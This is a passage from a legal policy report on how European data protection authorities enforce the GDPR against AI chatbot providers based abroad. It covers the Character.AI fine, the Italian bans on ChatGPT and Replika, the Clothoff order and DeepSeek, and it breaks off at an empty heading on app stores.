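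They also decided to create a quick response team for urgent and sensitive cases, on the condition that it would not limit any authority's power to act. The team can therefore help authorities warn each other of a coming ban, but it cannot require them to delay a ban or join one.

The task force remains best known for its 2024 report. The Board has since addressed some of the same questions in general guidance. On 8 July 2026 it adopted guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, according to Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*. Such guidelines make authorities less likely to interpret the law differently, but they do not establish whether a particular company has broken it.

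### The 2025 regulation on procedure

Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which is meant to speed up joint cases, entered into force on 1 January 2026. It covers investigations opened and complaints lodged after 2 April 2027, according to *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* by the Irish law firm Matheson.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) will not cover providers that have no EU establishment. Article 1 limits the law to cross-border processing, and Article 2 adopts the GDPR's definitions, under which cross-border processing requires an establishment in the EU. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* describes the law more broadly, as covering data use that affects people in several member states, which would seem to include DeepSeek.

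An authority that receives a complaint must first decide provisionally whether the case is cross-border. If the company has no EU establishment, the case is not cross-border, and national procedure applies from then on.

| | Company with a lead authority, from April 2027 | Company with no EU office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The lead authority, after consulting the others | Each national authority, for its own country |
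| Time to produce a draft decision | 15 months, with one extension of up to 12 months | No EU deadline |
| Sharing case information | Within a week, through a common electronic file | Voluntary, or on request under Article 61 |
| The company's access to the file and right to reply | Common EU rules | The law of each country |
| Disagreement between authorities | The EDPB can issue a binding decision | Usually, each decision stands |

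A decision that misses the deadlines is still valid, but a court must take them into account when someone complains that an authority has neglected a case. A person who complains about a chatbot whose provider has no EU establishment will not have these deadlines as a benchmark.

The regulation's rules on urgent requests to the Board under Article 66 of the GDPR probably do not apply to a provider with no EU office either, because Article 1 limits the whole regulation to cross-border processing. This is the one uncertain point, since the transitional rules refer to "all cases" under the urgency procedure.

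### Duplication, silence and speed

Clearview is the clearest example of duplicated work. Each authority that took up the case had to decide for itself whether the GDPR covered the company and whether the same database broke the law. The French, Italian and Greek authorities fined Clearview, as the Dutch authority did later, but the Austrian authority found a breach and imposed no fine.

Italy's Garante stopped ChatGPT there, Spain's authority opened a preliminary investigation, and some other authorities sent questions. A person could use the chatbot in Nice but not across the border in Ventimiglia, although OpenAI handled the data the same way in both places.

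Most authorities took no visible action. The task force's report refers to investigations by "several" authorities, out of 30 countries. When the Board discussed DeepSeek, its spokesperson also said that "several" had started to act, according to Insurance Journal's *DeepSeek May Face Further Regulatory Actions, EU Privacy Watchdog Says* (2025).

A small authority has understandable reasons not to investigate a large AI company. The investigation is expensive, the company may not pay a fine, and a bigger authority may do the work anyway. By law, an authority has to handle complaints but can largely decide how far to investigate them. In *TR v Land Hessen* (2024), the Court of Justice held that even an authority that finds a breach does not have to impose a fine or other corrective measure if none is necessary.

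The argument for parallel powers is that one willing authority can act without asking the others. The Garante restricted ChatGPT four months after its launch. If OpenAI had already had its Irish office, the Garante would have had to show exceptional circumstances, and its order could have lasted only three months unless the Board intervened. Under the new regulation, a lead authority may take up to 27 months to produce a draft decision in a complex case. If it misses that deadline, another authority that has already warned of a need to act can take temporary measures without proving urgency.

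This is a good argument for emergency measures, because an authority needs little evidence from other countries to see that a chatbot has no age check or privacy notice. The argument is weaker for the long investigation that follows, where the authority has to find out what was in the training data and whether the safeguards worked. An authority working alone may have no evidence except what the company chooses to send, so pooling staff would help.

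## Getting answers from a company abroad

An authority cannot inspect an office in California or China, so it has to rely on written answers and on what it can observe of the service. Article 31 of the GDPR requires the company to cooperate, but the authority has no way to force a reply from abroad.

### Finding the company and sending the questions

The authority first needs to know which legal entity runs the service, since it cannot address an order to an app. The privacy notice should name that entity, because the GDPR requires every controller to identify itself to the people whose data it uses. If the notice is missing or vague, the authority can check the terms of service, company registers and the seller's name in an app store. Many American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, where every company must have a registered agent to accept legal papers on its behalf.

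A company's name gives an authority someone to write to, but sometimes little idea of who makes the decisions. In October 2025 the Garante issued an urgent order over ClothOff, a website that turns photographs of people into fake nudes. *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) identifies the company behind it as AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd, in the British Virgin Islands.

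The authority then sends its questions and keeps proof that they arrived, because legal deadlines often run from the date of receipt. For example, the Garante's order restricting DeepSeek, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), took effect the day the company received it. The GDPR sets no time limit for answering an authority's questions, and the Garante gave DeepSeek's companies 20 days to answer.

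The most useful requests are for documents that the company should already have. The GDPR requires most companies to keep a written record of how they use personal data. Before a company starts a use that is likely to be risky, it must also write an impact assessment, which describes the risks and how the company will reduce them. A dated document is better evidence than an answer that lawyers drafted in response to a request, and failure to produce a required document is evidence that the company didn't comply.

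### Testing the service from outside

An authority can establish some facts without the company's help. Its staff can open an account, enter a child's date of birth, read the privacy notice and ask the company to delete their data. They can record which servers the app contacts, or ask the chatbot about real people and see whether it makes things up. If the model is open-weight, they can run it on their own machines.

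These tests cannot show what was in the training data, how long the company keeps conversations, whether its employees read them, or whether a delete button erases anything from its servers. To find out, the authority needs the company's cooperation, information from a former employee, or help from a regulator in the company's own country.

Testing also matters because an authority needs some evidence to keep a case going. The Garante's staff can close a complaint after the preliminary investigation if they have no evidence of a breach, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2025*. Without outside tests, a company could therefore benefit from not answering the authority's questions.

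### When the company does not answer

Refusing to cooperate is a separate breach, under Article 31 of the GDPR, and an authority can add it to whatever else it finds, as the French authority did with Clearview. This breach falls under the lower of the GDPR's two caps on fines, while failing to give an authority the access it is entitled to under Article 58(1) falls under the higher one. Lawyers could argue about whether leaving a questionnaire unanswered counts as failing to give "access", but Italian law avoids the problem by applying the higher cap to anyone who ignores the Garante's requests for information.

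A company may have a legal reason to withhold some answers. In EU competition cases, companies must answer factual questions and hand over documents, but the European Commission cannot make them admit that they broke the law. A similar limit probably applies in data protection cases, but it would not excuse a company from saying how many Italian users it has.

An authority can also treat a company's silence as a failure to demonstrate compliance, but it still has to establish the basic facts, such as who runs the service and whose data it uses, or a court may overturn the decision. When a company doesn't answer, authorities therefore tend to focus on breaches they can see for themselves, such as a missing privacy notice or an ineffective age check.

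### The EU representative

The duty to appoint an EU representative under Article 27 of the GDPR is meant to make companies abroad easier to reach. Public bodies are exempt, and so are companies that use personal data only occasionally, without large-scale use of sensitive data and with little risk to people. A chatbot open to the public uses personal data constantly, so its provider will almost never qualify for the second exemption.

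The company needs only one representative, based in an EU country where some of the people whose data it uses are located. Authorities and members of the public can contact the representative in addition to the company or instead of it. The representative keeps a copy of the record of data uses and must answer when an authority demands information.

One representative can serve many companies, but it cannot also be a client's data protection officer, the adviser who monitors compliance, because that officer must be independent and a representative takes instructions. The company does not have to tell any authority whom it has appointed, but it must name the representative in its privacy notice, so an authority can usually notice within a few minutes if there isn't one.

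In a decision announced in May 2021, the Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com €525,000 solely for having no representative in the EU. The website published people's names and addresses, and often their phone numbers. Many of these people did not know they were listed, and those in the EU had no local contact through whom to get their details removed. The authority also ordered the site to appoint a representative or pay €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000. Nine other European authorities and Canada's privacy regulator worked with the Dutch authority on the case.

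The case did not involve AI, but it is a useful precedent for enforcement against AI companies because the authority did not have to work out where the site got its data or whether publishing them was lawful. However, a company willing to ignore the duty to appoint a representative may ignore the fine as well.

### Why the representative does not pay the company's fines

The EDPB's 2018 draft guidelines suggested that authorities could fine a representative for the company's breaches, but the final 2019 version dropped the idea. A&L Goodbody's *EDPB publishes finalised Guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR* explains that a representative is directly liable only for its own duties, which are to keep records and to answer an authority's requests for information. An authority can send the representative an order or a fine meant for the company, but the company still owes the fine. Bird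 & Bird's *EDPB Publishes Finalised Guidelines on Territorial Scope* welcomed the change.

The argument for holding representatives liable rests on recital 80 of the GDPR, under which the representative should be "subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company does not comply. Baldo Sansó Rondón relied on it in an English case, *Rondón v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021). World Compliance, an American company, had included him in a database, and he sued its representative, a British LexisNexis company, over the alleged breaches, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers*.

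Mrs Justice Collins Rice struck out the claim on 28 May 2021, according to Law Gazette's *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd* (2021). She held that recital 80 had to be read as a whole, and that lawmakers who wanted representatives to be liable would have said so more clearly in the articles, according to Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*. She still described the job as "a considerably fuller role than a mere postbox", as quoted in EDPO's *England and Wales High Court rules that the GDPR Art. 27 Representative*. EDPO sells representative services, so the ruling suited its business.

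JD Supra reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in early 2022, but no appeal judgment seems to have followed. The ruling does not bind EU courts. It came from a private claim, but the judge's reasoning would apply equally to a regulator's fine.

Article 30 of Spain's 2018 data protection act, by contrast, lets the Spanish authority impose measures on the representative jointly with the company when the people affected are in Spain. The representative can try to recover what it pays from its client. This would solve much of the problem of collecting fines, but it is doubtful whether a country can add such a liability to an EU regulation that does not provide for it.

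The EDPB's interpretation seems the better one. Article 27 describes a point of contact, and few law firms would accept the work for a few thousand euros a year if they might owe €20 million for a client's conduct. Under this interpretation, however, a representative makes it no easier to collect a fine. It helps an authority deliver papers and get documents, although it knows only what the company tells it. It also gives the authority someone in the EU to penalise if nobody answers.

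### The Character.AI investigation

The Garante's investigation of Character.AI is the fullest recent example of these steps. It began on 7 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, an entry in a database of technology regulation. The Garante opened it on its own initiative, about two weeks after Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become obsessed with one of its chatbots.

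Character Technologies answered the Garante's questions, explaining that it had at first used an "age gate", which asked new users for their date of birth and should have refused an account to anyone under 16 in the European Economic Area. The Garante tested the gate in April 2025, and a test user in Italy who gave an age of 15 was able to register, according to *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele* (Mancino, 2026).

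The Garante fined the company €158,000 on 3 July 2026, almost 20 months after opening the case, and announced the decision six days later. The table compares the breaches the regulator first alleged with those it found, as listed by Digital Policy Alert.

| GDPR article | What it requires | Alleged in 2024 | Found in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5(2) | Be able to demonstrate compliance | No | Yes |
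| 12(1), 13 and 14 | Tell people clearly how the company uses their data | Yes | Yes |
| 21(1) and (4) | Let people object, and tell them that they can | Yes | No |
| 24(1) | Take suitable measures to comply | Yes | Yes |
| 25(2) | Protect people's data by default | Yes | Yes |
| 27(1) | Appoint an EU representative | Yes | Yes |
| 27(4) | Make the representative available for contact | Yes | No |
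| 35(1) | Assess the impact before starting a risky use | Yes | Yes |

Character Technologies appointed a representative and wrote an impact assessment, but did both late. It also made other changes during the investigation, which the Garante acknowledged but did not consider sufficient. Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026) reports that the Garante also ordered the company to make its age checks work properly, set minors' profiles to private by default, and prevent blocked minors from trying again. The Garante calls the last measure a "cooling-off period", and had already required one from Replika.

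The company had 120 days from receiving the decision to report what it had done. If it received the decision in early July, the deadline fell around the start of November. By early December 2026, neither the Garante nor the company had announced whether the company had complied, paid or appealed.

Italian law gives a company abroad 60 days to challenge a decision in court. Within the same period, it can instead end the dispute by obeying the orders and paying half the fine, in this case €79,000. An appeal can go unnoticed for some time. A note on the Garante's decision about Replika, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), records Luka's challenge.

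### Why the fine was so small

Some of the breaches fall under the higher cap, so the maximum was at least €20 million. The Garante imposed less than 1% of that. The Dutch authority had fined Locatefamily.com more than three times as much for a single breach, and the Garante had fined Luka €5 million over Replika.

The most likely explanation is the kind of breach involved. PYMNTS's *Italy Penalizes Character.AI Owner Over Child Safety and Privacy Controls* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the Garante concluded Luka lacked an adequate legal basis for using its users' data. The breaches listed for Character Technologies do not include one of Article 6, on legal basis, and consist mostly of poor information, weak default settings and late paperwork. These can still be serious when the users include children, but they are easier to fix.

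The company's answers to questions and changes to its service probably helped as well. The Garante may also have considered the company's finances or the number of Italian users.

The Garante's record does not suggest that it kept this sum small so that a company with no Italian assets would pay voluntarily. It fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 with no obvious way to collect, and Garante Privacy's *Press Room* lists a €2 million fine on Lusha, which sells business contact details, less than three weeks after the Character.AI announcement.

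### How an authority can tell that cooperation is real

A company can answer every letter on time and still change very little. A regulator can check by getting the company to describe a safeguard precisely and then trying to get round it, as the April 2025 test shows. If Character Technologies had said only that it took child safety seriously, the Garante would have had no specific safeguard to test.

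Compliance with the three orders of July 2026 is also fairly easy to check from Rome. A tester can register as a 15-year-old, try again a minute later with an adult's date of birth, and then repeat this with a new email address or on another phone. A second account can check whether a minor's profile is visible to strangers. The testers should use ordinary home connections and come back some months later, since a company could fix the service for the inspection and loosen its controls afterwards.

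The harder case is a child who enters a false date of birth the first time. According to Mancino, the Garante does not accept a declared date of birth as a sufficient check. The authority would need to see the company's figures, such as how many accounts it has closed because the user seemed to be a child, and ask how the company arrived at them. Lying to the Garante is a crime in Italy, but this is unlikely to deter an employee in California much.

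An authority should also be careful about taking credit for a company's changes. In autumn 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a bigger change than any of the Garante's three orders. TIME links the decision to Garcia's lawsuit and others in the United States. A change made because of American lawsuits may make a company look cooperative to an Italian regulator, and it protects Italian children just as well, but it is weak evidence that the company would obey an Italian order requiring something its American lawyers had not already recommended.

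## Temporary bans

In 2023 the Garante ordered the companies behind Replika and ChatGPT to stop using data about people in Italy at once, and did most of its investigating afterwards. Both companies closed their services to Italy and changed them in order to reopen. No fine on an AI company has so far had such a quick effect. Character.AI, by contrast, stayed open in Italy while the Garante investigated it.

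### What an authority has to show

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets an authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Processing means almost anything a company can do with personal data, including collecting and storing it. An order can be narrow, such as a ban on training models with users' conversations, or cover all the personal data of everyone in the country.

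The article contains no special test for urgent cases. Recital 129 requires every binding measure to be necessary and proportionate, and the authority must give its reasons in writing. It should also hear the company before it acts, although the Garante heard Luka and OpenAI only after issuing its orders.

An authority can impose a temporary ban before it finishes its investigation. The evidence against Replika in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) consisted of journalists' tests of the app, user reviews in the app stores, Luka's published terms and privacy policy, and the Garante's own check of the sign-up process. All of it was publicly accessible and could have been collected in a day or two.

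The Garante's four members normally decide together, but the president can sign an order alone if a matter is too urgent to wait for a meeting. The panel must then meet within 30 days, and if it does not approve the order at that meeting, the order loses effect from the day the president signed it. The president signed the Replika and ChatGPT orders this way, while the full panel adopted the January 2025 order against DeepSeek.

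The Garante imposed the 2023 orders for as long as its investigations lasted, with no fixed end date, so a "temporary" ban of this kind can run for months. The orders took effect on receipt and gave the company 20 days to reply, as did the later order against DeepSeek.

### Why the company has to switch off the service

These orders are addressed to the company and concern its use of data. They do not tell Italian internet providers to cut off a website. The jurist Vitalba Azzollini (2023) made this point about ChatGPT in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, when others were describing the order as a block on the service. People still often call these orders blocks, as does the Garante, for example in its press release *AI* (2025) on Replika.

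A company that may not use any data about users in Italy has to close its chatbot there, normally by blocking Italian internet addresses. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user typed, and it usually processes an account and an internet address as well. People can often still get in through a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

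If the company ignores the ban, it risks a further fine. In Italy, ignoring the ban is also a crime punishable by three months to two years in prison, though this will probably not worry an executive who never travels there.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The leaked data also included paying subscribers' names, email addresses, billing details and partial card numbers. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and emailed 440 affected users in Italy, according to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025).

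Press reports of the leak led the Garante to open its case, but it did not mention the leak in the order that the president signed on 30 March. The Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) gives other grounds:

- OpenAI told neither its users nor the people in its training data what it was doing with their data.
- It had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
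- ChatGPT's statements about people were not always true.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13, so younger children could get unsuitable answers.

Some Italian lawyers objected to the procedure. Carlo Blengino, in a mailing-list message that Benedetto (2023) answered, complained that the president had acted alone on grounds of extreme urgency without explaining what was urgent. His objection was reasonable, because ChatGPT had been available for four months, OpenAI had already fixed the leak, and the panel was able to meet OpenAI's managers by video six days after the order. The panel approved the order on 8 April, which resolved the problem of the president acting alone but did not explain the urgency.

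OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and told the Garante that it was ready to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The company asked for a meeting on 3 April, had one on 5 April, and then wrote twice, asking the Garante to lift the ban.

On 11 April the panel agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met the conditions set out in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Most were due by 30 April, and the ban would be suspended only once OpenAI had met those. The table groups the nine conditions and gives OpenAI's response, mainly as Chiara describes it.

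| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data, and show users the notice before they sign up | 30 April | Published a new privacy notice |
| Let people object to training on their data, whether it comes from the web or from their chats | 30 April | Added an opt-out for users and a way to request removal |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or have the data erased if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Let users report errors and ask for corrections |
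| Stop using the contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interests | 30 April | Chose legitimate interests |
| Ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age, and turn away minors | 30 April | Added an age check |
| Plan stronger age checks to keep out under-13s, and older minors without a parent's consent | Plan by 31 May, in use from 30 September | Hired the firm Yoti to check ages by selfie, identity document or credit card |
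| Run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Chose a campaign online and in two newspapers, without the Garante's agreement |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied, and reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day, about four weeks after closing it.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with concrete changes to a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It contrasts this result with the €15 million fine the Garante imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a Rome court annulled in March 2026. OpenAI may already have been planning some of the changes, but they closely match the Garante's list of demands and came 17 days after it, so the ban was probably the main cause.

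The changes were also small enough to make in 17 days, since they were mostly notices, web forms and a question about age. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify training on scraped data, and it did not require OpenAI to retrain its models.

The ban did even less for people who appeared in the training data but had never used ChatGPT. In its reasoning, the Garante extended the ban to all the data of people in Italy, which, read literally, includes theirs. But blocking users in Italy did not change the model, so a user in France could still ask it about a councillor in Bari. The objection and correction tools gave these people some recourse, if they knew about them.

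Of the conditions the Garante set, OpenAI handled the information campaign worst. The Garante complained that OpenAI had gone ahead without its agreement, asked for a new plan, and in June 2023 judged the new proposals too weak. By then ChatGPT was already available in Italy again, because OpenAI had met the conditions for its return on time and the campaign was not due until later. The Garante had reserved the right to take further urgent measures if OpenAI fell short, but it did not close ChatGPT again and instead dealt with the campaign when it fined OpenAI in 2024.

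### Replika from ban to fine

The Replika order came eight weeks before the one against OpenAI. The companion app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. In tests by journalists and checks by the Garante, the chatbot kept talking to users who said they were children, and some of its replies were plainly unsuitable for them. App store reviewers complained of unwanted sexual content.

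The app stores rated Luka's app, Replika, for people over 17, but its terms banned only children under 13 and required a parent's permission for other minors. The Garante also worried that Luka's advertising of Replika as a way to improve users' mood and calm their anxiety could increase the risk to emotionally fragile people.

Companies often justify using customers' data by saying that they need it to fulfil a contract. The legal argument was that Luka could not do this for children, because under Italian law a minor cannot enter into a contract for a service like Replika that involves handing over so much personal data. The president signed the ban on 2 February 2023.

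According to the Garante's 2025 decision, Luka cut off Replika's app and website in Italy. On 31 March and again on 26 April, it asked the Garante to lift the ban. By then it had added an age check to its sign-up pages and stopped offering sexual conversations to new users. After a hearing on 31 May, it also promised users in Italy a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content. It argued that asking for a payment card would be another age check.

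On 22 June the Garante suspended the ban, subject to six conditions. Luka had to show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they signed up, put an age gate on every registration page, and add a cooling-off period for children the system had refused. It also had to give users an easy way to exercise their rights, and submit plans for keeping minors out and for letting users flag inappropriate replies. In July Luka replied that it had done all this and would apply the measures in Italy when the service reopened.

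Luka had meanwhile tried to get the case away from the Garante. In May 2023 it said that it had a single EU establishment, in the Netherlands, where staff took part in decisions about its data and models. If so, the Dutch authority would have been the lead authority. But Luka did not name the Dutch company or send any document to prove its existence, and its privacy policy and terms of service never mentioned one. The Garante pointed out that without a name it could not ask the Dutch authority to check.

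The Garante also had to show that Luka had offered Replika to people in Italy. It relied on Luka's letter of March 2023, in which the company said it had promptly cut off access from Italy. A company that reports complying with a ban may therefore give the authority proof that the GDPR applied to it.

In February 2024 the Garante sent Luka formal charges. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. On 10 April 2025 the Garante fined it €5 million for breaches that existed on the day of the ban.

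- **Legal basis.** Luka had not worked out which legal basis covered which use of data. Its privacy policy said only that it used data where necessary for the service, with consent, or where the law otherwise allowed. It had an impact assessment that went into more detail, but the document had no date, so it did not prove that Luka had done the work before February 2023.
- **Information.** The privacy policy was only in English. It did not say how long Luka kept data or that the service was for adults, and it did not separate running the chatbot from improving the model behind it.
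- **Age checks.** Luka had none, although it said that it excluded minors.

The Garante dropped its charges about children's consent, reasoning that Luka had no duty to find a legal basis for using minors' data because it did not offer Replika to them. This is a little hard to reconcile with the 2023 order, in which the lack of a legal basis for children's data was one of the main complaints.

The decision also shows that Luka was only partly meeting the conditions of 2023. Luka had fixed its legal bases on paper, but its privacy policy was still only in English. A user could sign up with a false age and then correct it in the profile settings without losing access. A user could also get around the 24-hour cooling-off period by opening a private browser window and entering a new email address, even one that did not exist. The system meant to detect children from their language reacted only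 to particular inputs, such as an explicit statement that the user was a minor. Luka had told the Garante in July 2023 that it had put these safeguards in place. The Garante gave it 30 days to repair them and did not renew the ban.

At the same time, the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka develops and trains its model. Luka had said in 2023 that it used short extracts from conversations and users' reactions to replies, after removing names and other identifiers. The Garante asked about the risk assessments, categories of data and anonymisation methods. This inquiry concerns the harder question of whether Luka may use such intimate conversations for training at all.

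Luka challenged the decision in court. No ruling had become public by early December 2026, nearly four years after the ban.

### The Clothoff order

The Garante used the same power against Clothoff, whose operator had much less to lose than OpenAI or Luka, which are companies with known managers and ordinary customers. Clothoff makes fake nudes, and users can change the pose or swap the face. Garante Privacy (2026) describes press reports of victims who were mostly women and included entertainers, politicians and minors.

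The Garante sent questions to the operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands, on 6 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. It issued the urgent order on 1 October and announced it two days later. Liguori and Ciapparelli report that the operator had no effective way to keep minors off the site or stop users from uploading pictures of children. The Garante also found that the "Fake" label on the site's pictures was so faint that users could easily remove it. datenschutz notizen's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders an immediate stop to deepfake app* (2025) adds that the operator did not check whether the people in the photographs had consented.

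As Liguori and Ciapparelli describe it, the order limits the use of data for Italian users. An operator could therefore comply fully and still generate nude images of a woman in Milan for a customer in Zurich. The user's location is a poor guide to who needs protection, because people without an account can also be victims.

It is unclear whether Clothoff ever became unavailable in Italy. CoinGeek's *Italy warns on AI deepfakes, UK critiques Grok for explicit images* describes it as "temporarily blocked" in October 2025, but reports that the Garante named it again in January 2026, together with Grok and ChatGPT, as a service that makes it easy to misuse other people's images. The new warning suggests that people in Italy could still use the site, but this is weak evidence because the Garante may have named Clothoff only as a notorious example.

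The Garante has since targeted users of AI services. Its *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025* (2025) is a formal warning to people who use deepfake services on the voices or images of others. Many of them live in Italy, where the Garante can identify and fine them. The warning might make a teenager reconsider, but it will not stop someone determined to harm an ex-partner.

According to the explanatory text of a deepfake bill in the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of the Italian parliament, the existing system is inadequate because victims have no urgent procedure designed for deepfakes. They use one meant for something else, which is too slow to keep up with the spread of the pictures.

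### When a ban works

OpenAI and Luka both wanted to return to Italy. OpenAI had clear reasons, since it was selling subscriptions, competing with larger companies and facing questions from other European authorities. Luka told the Garante that only a very small share of its users were in Italy, yet it asked twice in two months for the ban to end and offered to change its product for the Italian market. A country can have leverage over a company that hopes to grow in Europe even if few of the company's users live there, because a ban brings bad publicity elsewhere and other authorities may copy it.

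How much a provider loses by complying matters as much. OpenAI could meet its conditions with notices, forms and age checks that left ChatGPT the same product. Luka gave up sexual conversations in Italy, a real loss, but could still sell its companion app. Clothoff would have to get consent from the people in the photographs, and few of its customers would want a service that asked for it. The operator also has no respectable brand to protect, so its main reason to obey would be fear of punishment, and the Garante has little power to punish a company in the British Virgin Islands.

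Luka's behaviour also suggests that a company is more likely to respond to a ban than to a threatened fine. Luka wrote to the Garante repeatedly during the ban, but ignored the formal charges in 2024, after the ban was suspended. It may have had other reasons, perhaps to save on legal costs or because it expected to do better in court. Still, an authority would be wise to get as much as it can before it lets a service reopen, since both OpenAI's information campaign and Luka's cooling-off period fell short of what the Garante had asked for.

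### The harm to users

One objection to bans is that they hurt the people they are meant to protect. In April 2023, students, programmers and translators in Italy lost access to ChatGPT, which they used every day, because OpenAI had a poor privacy notice. The Garante's ban on Replika was meant to protect emotionally fragile people, but some of them may have depended on the companion they suddenly lost.

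In both orders, the Garante replied that it had extended the ban to everyone because the companies did not check ages and so could not block only children. This is a good reason in the case of Replika, whose chatbot gave sexual replies and did not react when a user said they were a child. It was reasonable to suspend the app for a few months to stop this, and Luka could shorten the ban by fixing the problem.

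The case for an immediate ban was weaker for ChatGPT. Missing age checks were only one of several complaints, and the closure did not help the people affected by the complaints about training. The Garante could have ordered OpenAI to make the same changes by the end of April and threatened to ban the service if it failed. OpenAI would probably have taken that threat seriously, since it asked for a meeting four days after the ban order. But in early 2023 no European authority had yet shown that it would shut a major AI service, so the threat might have been less convincing. Since ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy, companies are more likely to believe an authority that sets a deadline first.

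## DeepSeek, app stores and business customers

When a provider abroad ignores a data protection authority, the authority can still act against companies and public bodies in the EU that distribute or use the service. In 2025 the Berlin commissioner asked Apple and Google to block DeepSeek's chatbot in their German app stores, after the company had not complied with requests from Italy's Garante and then from Berlin. Swedish and Finnish regulators had already acted against police forces that used Clearview's face search.

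### The Italian order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart within days of the company releasing its R1 model in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante sent questions to the two Chinese companies that run the service. QuotidianoPiù (2025) reported that the Garante asked which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept the data on servers in China. The Garante also asked what they had used to train the model and, if they had scraped the web, how they had informed the people concerned.

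The companies had 20 days to reply but answered the next day. According to the order published by Garante Privacy, they wrote that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. They did not answer the main questions about their use of data.

On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but found that the website still worked. New users had trouble registering, which DeepSeek, in a notice on the site, blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks", but existing users could log in as usual. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy and that the GDPR therefore applied. That day it ordered both companies to stop using the data of people in Italy.

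The Garante found several breaches, nearly all visible from the website or the companies' reply. The privacy policy was only in English and did not match each use of data to a legal basis. The policy also disclosed that DeepSeek stored users' data in China, which the Garante treated as a breach of Article 32, the GDPR's rule on security. The Garante also found that DeepSeek had no EU representative and that the companies' reply breached the duty to cooperate.

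The Garante called this ban "definitive", although it adopted it as an urgent measure and left the investigation open. The order has no end date and sets no conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI got a list of conditions in 2023 because it asked for a meeting and wanted to resume service in Italy. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not want to operate there, so there was little to negotiate.

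The Garante's questions may have had more effect than its order, since DeepSeek had removed its app before the ban. That left only the website for the order to close. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force a year later, but that does not show whether DeepSeek complied.

### How other authorities responded

Christakis and Raj report that authorities in twelve other EU countries took some step or received a complaint. The table groups the authorities' actions in the first half of 2025.

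| Step | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Ordered DeepSeek to stop using people's data | Italy |
| Ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative | Greece |
| Sent questions, or announced that they would | Ireland, France, Croatia |
| Opened an investigation or analysis | Belgium, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Poland |
| Warned the public | Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland |
| Received a complaint from a consumer group | Belgium, Portugal, Spain |

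Greece got the clearest result. On 21 May 2025 its data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative, and a week later DeepSeek named Prighter, a firm in Vienna. The authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. Christakis and Raj conclude that authorities do best with demands that a company either meets or does not. That is true, but this demand was also very easy to meet, because DeepSeek only had to sign a contract with a service firm and could leave its servers and training data as they were.

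The public warnings took the authorities even less effort. Luxembourg's authority advised people never to type personal or confidential data into the chatbot, and Poland's recommended "extreme caution". A warning requires no reply from the company, but it can only affect people who read it. The study gives no evidence that users changed their habits.

DeepSeek behaved differently in South Korea, where the privacy regulator found that it was passing the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, part of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek admitted that it had not considered Korean law when it launched, and withdrew its app from the Korean stores on 15 February 2025. Before the app returned on 28 April, DeepSeek appointed a local representative, published a Korean privacy policy, added an age check, let users keep their prompts out of training and stopped sending prompts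 to Volcano Engine.

Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek took the Korean regulator more seriously because that regulator had once ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also think the Korean market may have mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European market. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from DeepSeek.

The regulators' demands also differed. The changes the study lists for Korea do not include moving the servers out of China, and existing users there kept their access throughout. The Garante banned the service two days after its first letter, and the Berlin commissioner later asked for a level of protection in China that DeepSeek probably could not provide on its own.

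### The notice to Apple and Google

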